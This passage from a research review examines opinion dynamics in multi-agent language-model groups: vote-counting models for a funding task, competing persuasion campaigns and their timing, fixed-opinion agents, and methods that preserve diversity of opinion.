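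This could reproduce the most common multiple-choice result without any idea of a midpoint. Suppose an agent counts its own opinion and the other agent's as one vote each, worth $\lambda$, and the model leans toward partial funding by an amount $h$ but has no preference between the other two options. When an agent that favors full funding meets one that favors no funding, each of those options scores $\lambda$ and partial funding scores $h$. When two agents that favor full funding meet, full funding scores $2\lambda$. If $h$ is between $\lambda$ and $2\lambda$, agents that disagree choose partial funding and agents that agree keep their opinion. A good fit would therefore not prove that the agents are compromising.

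The free answers about bombs are harder to reproduce. Llama 3's agents mostly end at partial funding when they start evenly split among the three positions, but mostly at no funding when 16 start at full funding and one at each of the other positions. Partial funding and no funding start with equal support in both cases, and the formula treats them alike except for the model's fixed leanings, so the same option should come out ahead both times. The leading option changes in the averages Cisneros-Velarde reports, so an agent's leaning must depend on something else, such as whether it is bargaining over an amount or reading an ethical objection.

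The averaging formula needs a number for every opinion, but many replies don't give one. Counting a reply such as "measured funding" as 0% would make the average drift toward zero even though no agent had proposed that. A forecast would have to treat replies without a number as a separate category and predict how often agents switch between giving a number and not giving one.

The most direct approach would be to measure how agents respond to each kind of meeting. A researcher could give an agent a current opinion of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% or no stated amount, and let it read another agent's opinion from the same list. That makes 36 combinations for each item, or 720 answers with 20 wordings of each combination, far fewer than the 3,600 in 20 full runs of 90 meetings. The wordings should include ethical objections as well as plain figures, because two agents at 50% may respond very differently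 to the two kinds.

Repeating the questions without another agent's opinion would measure the default for each item. Varying the agent's own opinion separately from the other agent's would show how much weight it gives to each. This matters because, in Llama 3's multiple-choice runs with a destructive reason for Thing A, an agent at partial funding and an agent at no funding both seem to keep their positions after they meet. A formula that only counts votes can't produce that result, since both agents have the same count of one vote for each position.

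The researcher could then simulate whole discussions from the measured answers and compare them with real runs not used in the measurements. Those runs should include groups that start with the same average but a different mix of views, such as all agents at 50% in one run and half at each extreme in another. If the forecasts work for one mix but not the other, the average alone is not enough to predict what the group will fund.

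## Can the outcome be steered, or diversity preserved?

A developer may want to influence a group's decision by shifting the agents' average opinion, or to preserve the variance in their opinions so that each agent still contributes a separate view. Pursuing one aim can undermine the other. The campaigns that Nasim and Fay tested, for instance, left agents with less varied opinions than they would have had without a campaign.

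### Two campaigns with equal budgets

In Nasim and Fay's experiment, two campaign agents compete to influence a population of 30 agents, each of which reads four others. The proponent is instructed to argue that a claim is true, and the challenger to argue that it is false. Each side can deliver 250 messages to random agents over 25 rounds, so an agent gets about eight from each side. Eight rounds without campaign messages follow, to test whether any effect lasts.

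Every campaign run has a matching run with the same network, personas and starting attitudes but no campaign. The campaign's effect is the difference between the two runs' final average attitudes, on a scale from −1 to +1. As with a solo control, subtracting removes drift that would have happened anyway. When nobody campaigned, agents moved 0.15 toward rejecting the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. This drift was about two fifths of the change when both sides campaigned, so the total change must have been nearly 0.4.

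| Claim | Evidence | Effect of campaigns on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The MMR vaccine causes autism | Clearly false | No campaign raised it |
| 5G networks harm health | Clearly false | The proponent's gain faded, the challenger's effect lasted |
| Genetically modified foods pose distinctive health risks | Mostly false | The proponent's gain faded, the challenger's effect lasted |
| Remote work reduces productivity | Contested | Opposite directions, at most 0.05 each |
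| Social media is a main cause of teenagers' mental health problems | Contested | Opposite directions, about 0.05 each |
| Economic growth can be fully separated from carbon emissions | Contested | Opposite directions |
| Nuclear power is the safest large-scale source of electricity | Well supported | Both sides raised it, the challenger by 0.08 |
| Vaccination has greatly reduced child mortality | Well supported | Both sides raised it, the challenger by 0.21 |

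On the five uncontested claims, the lasting effects follow the evidence more than the campaigner's role, partly because the campaign agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, often didn't argue their assigned side. A separate model classified every message without knowing who had sent it. On the MMR claim, 97% of the proponent's messages argued that the vaccine does not cause autism, so the population in effect faced two campaigns against the claim. On child mortality, 58% of the challenger's messages supported the claim it was supposed to attack.

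The results for genetically modified foods are better evidence that the population itself resists some messages, because both sides argued their assigned position in at least 76% of their messages, yet the proponent's gain still disappeared in the quiet rounds. A clearer test would use prewritten messages for all eight claims, each checked beforehand to make sure it argues the assigned side.

### Is there a best time to spend the budget?

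Nasim and Fay also compared three spending schedules, using the claim about growth and emissions. This claim had the least drift, and both campaigners mostly argued their assigned side. The early campaign spent its budget in rounds 1 to 9, the late one in rounds 17 to 25, and the sustained one across all 25.

The table shows the effect on agreement for the early and late schedules. A higher number favors the proponent, and a lower one favors the challenger. Three of the figures come from the paper, and the +0.09 is derived from the average difference it reports between matching and non-matching schedules.

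| | Challenger early | Challenger late |
|---|---|---|
| Proponent early | +0.06 | +0.15 |
| Proponent late | +0.09 | +0.03 |

If both sides spend early, the proponent can raise the effect from 0.06 to 0.09 by switching to late spending. The challenger's best reply is to switch to late as well, which lowers the effect to 0.03. The proponent then does better by going back to early (0.15), and the challenger follows again (0.06). One side always has a reason to change, so no pair of fixed schedules is stable (in game theory terms, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium).

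Sustained spending doesn't solve the problem, because it was never the best reply for either side. For example, a proponent that spent late gained 0.13 against a challenger that sustained its spending. The usual answer in such games is to choose at random. If early and late were the only options, a proponent that spent early 40% of the time would expect an effect of about 0.08 whatever the challenger did.

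These numbers are uncertain because most combinations had only eight runs, and the 95% intervals extend 0.03 to 0.10 on either side. When the researchers resampled their runs, 81% of the resamples had no stable pair. The same pattern appeared on the child mortality claim and in a network with two opposed communities, so chance is a less likely explanation.

Nasim and Fay then sent the same deliveries to a population of numerical agents that follow a bounded-confidence rule. With these agents, late spending by both sides was stable, because every message gives the same push and the last pushes count most. So the lack of a stable schedule comes from how language-model agents respond to messages, although the experiment doesn't show which feature of their responses causes it.

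Campaigns reduced the variance whichever direction the average moved. Nasim and Fay attribute this to a campaign giving everyone it reaches the same argument and moving those who disagree most the furthest. In the network with two opposed communities, campaigns mostly narrowed the gap between the communities and hardly changed the variety within each.

### Agents that never change their opinion

Like an outside campaign, an agent inside the group can exert steady pressure, by never changing its mind. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) placed up to ten such agents in populations of 50 running on Llama 3.2. The fixed agents always strongly agreed with a policy (+2), while the others started between −1 and +1. In each of ten rounds, every agent read all the others, and the ordinary agents could move one step. The table shows how far the ordinary agents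 moved on average.

| Fixed agents | AI regulation | Vaccine mandates | Stricter immigration policy | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

With ten fixed agents, the ordinary agents ended close to +2 on three of the four topics. But on those three, they also moved a long way without any fixed agents. After subtracting that drift, the effect was 1.1 to 1.5 points with ten fixed agents and less than 0.4 with two. On climate, the ordinary agents moved less with two fixed agents than with none.

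Berjawi and colleagues conclude that language-model groups are more susceptible to a persistent minority than classical models predict, because a Friedkin–Johnsen population moved only 0.47 with ten fixed agents. But they chose a version in which every ordinary agent stays half attached to its starting opinion. Suppose instead that agents simply adopt the average of the 49 opinions they read. Ten of those are always at +2, so the gap between the ordinary agents' average and +2 shrinks to 39/49 of its size each round. If the average starts at 0, the movement after ten rounds is

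$$2 - 2 \times \left(\tfrac{39}{49}\right)^{10} \approx 1.8$$

The Llama agents moved about this far, so the comparison may show only that they are less attached to their starting opinions than the chosen formula assumes.

Fixed agents had much less effect in Dhayalkar's simulations, in which 10,000 agents follow rules fitted to the answers of real models. Making up to 10% of the agents permanently confident in the true answer changed the final average by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did make consensus rarer, and with the rule fitted to Llama 3.1, the share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 100% to 0%.

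Some of that fall may come from how consensus is measured. Dhayalkar counts a run as consensus if the standard deviation is below 0.12. If this calculation includes the fixed agents, a run with 10% of agents fixed at 0.95 and the rest all at 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.135, so it would fail the test even though all the ordinary agents agreed.

The average changes only slightly, probably because the models' own drift acts in every exchange and cancels much of the fixed agents' influence. Each simulated agent reads one random neighbor per round for 30 rounds, so it meets a fixed agent only about three times, whereas Berjawi and colleagues' agents read all the fixed agents every round. But even with so few meetings, agents that always moved halfway toward their neighbor would close almost 80% of the gap to the fixed agents, so infrequent contact alone probably doesn't explain the small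 change.

In the naming game, fixed agents can overturn a word that a population has already settled on. Passaro and colleagues found that the median share of fixed agents needed ranged from well under 1% to more than 40%, depending on the model, the network and which word the population was using. In 15 cases, all with Llama, the population abandoned the established word without any fixed agents, so researchers who always included some would have wrongly credited them with the change. The effect can also last after the fixed agents leave, as it did for some majorities in De Marzo and colleagues' groups.

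Agents prompted to be stubborn change their opinions less often, but they still change them. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) compared agents prompted with different levels of stubbornness. From the lowest level to the highest, the chance that an agent changed its opinion after an exchange fell from 78% to 51% for GPT-4o mini and from 64% to 33% for DeepSeek. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) found that making agents more resistant to influence protects a group from a persistent agent but makes agreement harder.

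Suppose that one of the 18 agents in the funding experiment stays at 0% and the others always move halfway toward the figure of the agent they meet. In 90 random meetings, the fixed agent takes part in about ten, and each time its partner's figure halves. If the other 17 agents start at an average of 50%, they should end at about 37%. A larger fall would mean that they were moving more than halfway toward zero when they met the fixed agent.

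### Three ways to slow the loss of variety

Fadel and colleagues tested three strategies for keeping opinions varied in discussions of contested questions. None of them retrains the model.

The first, Private Anchor, has each agent write a private reply that no other agent reads, and then a public one. The prompt for the public reply instructs the agent to give its own view a weight between 75% and 95%. The weight rises to 95% when several neighbors have just shifted in the same direction and seem to be following the group rather than responding to a reason.

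Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate removes names from the agents' arguments, merges near-duplicates and groups the arguments by side before agents see them. If one side has almost vanished, the method shows its recent arguments again. Each agent then answers twice, once with each side's arguments listed first. Its opinion changes only if both answers would move it in the same direction, and then only by the smaller amount, so answers that would move it up by 0.33 and 0.67 move it up by 0.33. An agent that hasn't moved for two rounds also has to consider an argument for the opposite side.

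In Role-Grounded Reasoning, an agent with a role such as nurse or shop owner first writes a sentence about its everyday concerns in that role, and then has to use it in its argument. The prompt also includes the rule that the number of people who agree is never a reason.

The researchers ran each strategy in 108 groups and compared each run with the matching run without the strategy. They measured the private and public replies in Private Anchor separately, which gave four series.

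| Series | Runs with more variance than the matching run | Average variance in round 10 | Average round by which variance had halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy | – | 0.113 | 2.8 |
| Private Anchor, public replies | 65 of 108 | 0.179 | 3.9 |
| Private Anchor, private replies | 68 of 108 | 0.169 | 2.9 |
| Order-balanced debate | 84 of 108 | 0.226 | 4.0 |
| Role-grounded reasoning | 74 of 108 | 0.187 | 3.6 |

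In three of the series, the variance took about one round longer to halve, but by round ten it had halved in most runs of every series. This delay is useful only if the discussion ends before the diversity is gone.

Order-balanced debate worked best. Groups otherwise lost more variance than solo agents did, and this strategy prevented about half of that extra loss. No groups ended in complete agreement, compared with 21 without a strategy. But some of the improvement is built in, because the rule blocks any change unless both answers support it. It would also block some changes that an agent had good reason to make. The same model scores the final opinions and determines which changes go through, so the measurement isn't independent of the strategy.

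Texts written with role-grounded reasoning can look diverse without differing much in opinion, since a nurse and an accountant can give quite different reasons for the same conclusion. A simple classifier could identify the writer's role in 74% of the final texts, compared with 18% without the strategy, but groups whose roles became easier to recognize didn't reliably keep more variance.

Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, used a stricter method. They keep each agent's opinion as a number outside the language model, which only turns it into text. Another model reads each comment and scores its support for the claim as a number $e$ from 0 to 1. A formula then updates the listener's opinion $b$:

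$$b' = b + \eta\,(e - b) + \rho\,(b_0 - b)$$

Here $\eta$ is the agent's openness to persuasion, and $\rho$ pulls the agent back toward its starting opinion $b_0$. Groups with some stubborn agents kept disagreeing, at nearly the levels the theory predicts. Without this pull, the same groups almost agreed. A fixed minority of 5% to 40% moved the rest smoothly, with no tipping point, but the formula can't produce one.

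This approach reliably preserves disagreement because the designer chooses how much to preserve. But the language model's leanings can still affect the result. When every agent was very open to persuasion and the average opinion started at 0.50, groups using GPT-5.4 ended at 0.50, groups using Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.15, and groups using Llama 4 Scout at 0.01. Small errors in writing and reading opinions had accumulated in one direction.

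### What should a group that allocates money do?

Most of this evidence comes from other tasks, so applying it to funding involves some guesswork. The simplest precaution is to collect every agent's first answer before it reads anyone else's. Fadel and colleagues recommend this because 62% to 69% of the fall in groups' variance had happened by round two. However, solo agents also lost 45% of their variance in that round. After subtracting the solo loss, only about a fifth of the loss that discussion added had occurred by then.

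That makes a short discussion less harmful than a long one, and it is a reason to limit the number of rounds as well as to have the models first answer independently.

Longer discussions may add agreement without adding much information. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three agents answered questions with correct answers. By round twelve, 94% to 99% of the groups that had started split were unanimous, compared with about 36% when the agents reflected alone. Groups that went from a two-to-one split to unanimity settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, so a vote before the discussion would usually have given the same result.

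If the agents go on to discuss, each should probably keep seeing its own first answer. In an exploratory comparison in *Silent Dissent* (2026), one small model gave in to a majority on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't. The funding experiment's memory runs also support this for free answers, although they show agents their two most recent opinions rather than their first.

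Independent answers from copies of one model may still share the same leaning, and discussion makes them more alike. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend counting a whole group as one observation once its agents have interacted. A standard formula in statistics shows what is at stake. If the answers of $N$ agents have an average correlation of $r$, their average is only as precise as that of

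$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

independent agents. With 18 agents and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 1.9.

The evidence that combining different models in a group helps is mixed. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) found that, before discussion, the average distance between group members' survey answers was about 6.5 in groups running on one model, 9.5 in mixed groups and 18.8 in groups of people. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that mixing models improved results mainly by producing more distinct first answers, and made no further difference once the analysis accounted for those. It therefore makes sense to check how much the first answers differ, not just how many models a group uses.

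More variety among models doesn't guarantee better answers. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), a group of copies of the best single model did better than a mixed group. The copies were no more accurate after discussion than when their separate answers were pooled. Many funding questions have no correct answer, so these results can't show whether a mixed group would allocate money better.

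In the funding experiment, free answers kept more variety than choices from a menu, though partly because some replies named no amount. A sensible compromise would be to ask agents for a written reason and a percentage, but let them leave out the percentage. Nobody has tested this combination, and asking for a number might encourage agents to bargain.

Finally, a group should report the spread of its opinions along with the average, because the average is 50% both when all 18 agents choose 50% and when half choose 0% and half choose 100%. Reporting the spread before and after discussion, the number of agents that named no amount, and the result of a solo control would let readers see whether the agents agreed from the start or came to agree later. Whether people would make better funding decisions with this information is untested, but it would at least stop them from mistaking agreement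 that 18 copies reached by talking to each other for 18 separate endorsements. The same risk exists when a model facilitates a discussion among people and restates one proposal until it is the only one left.
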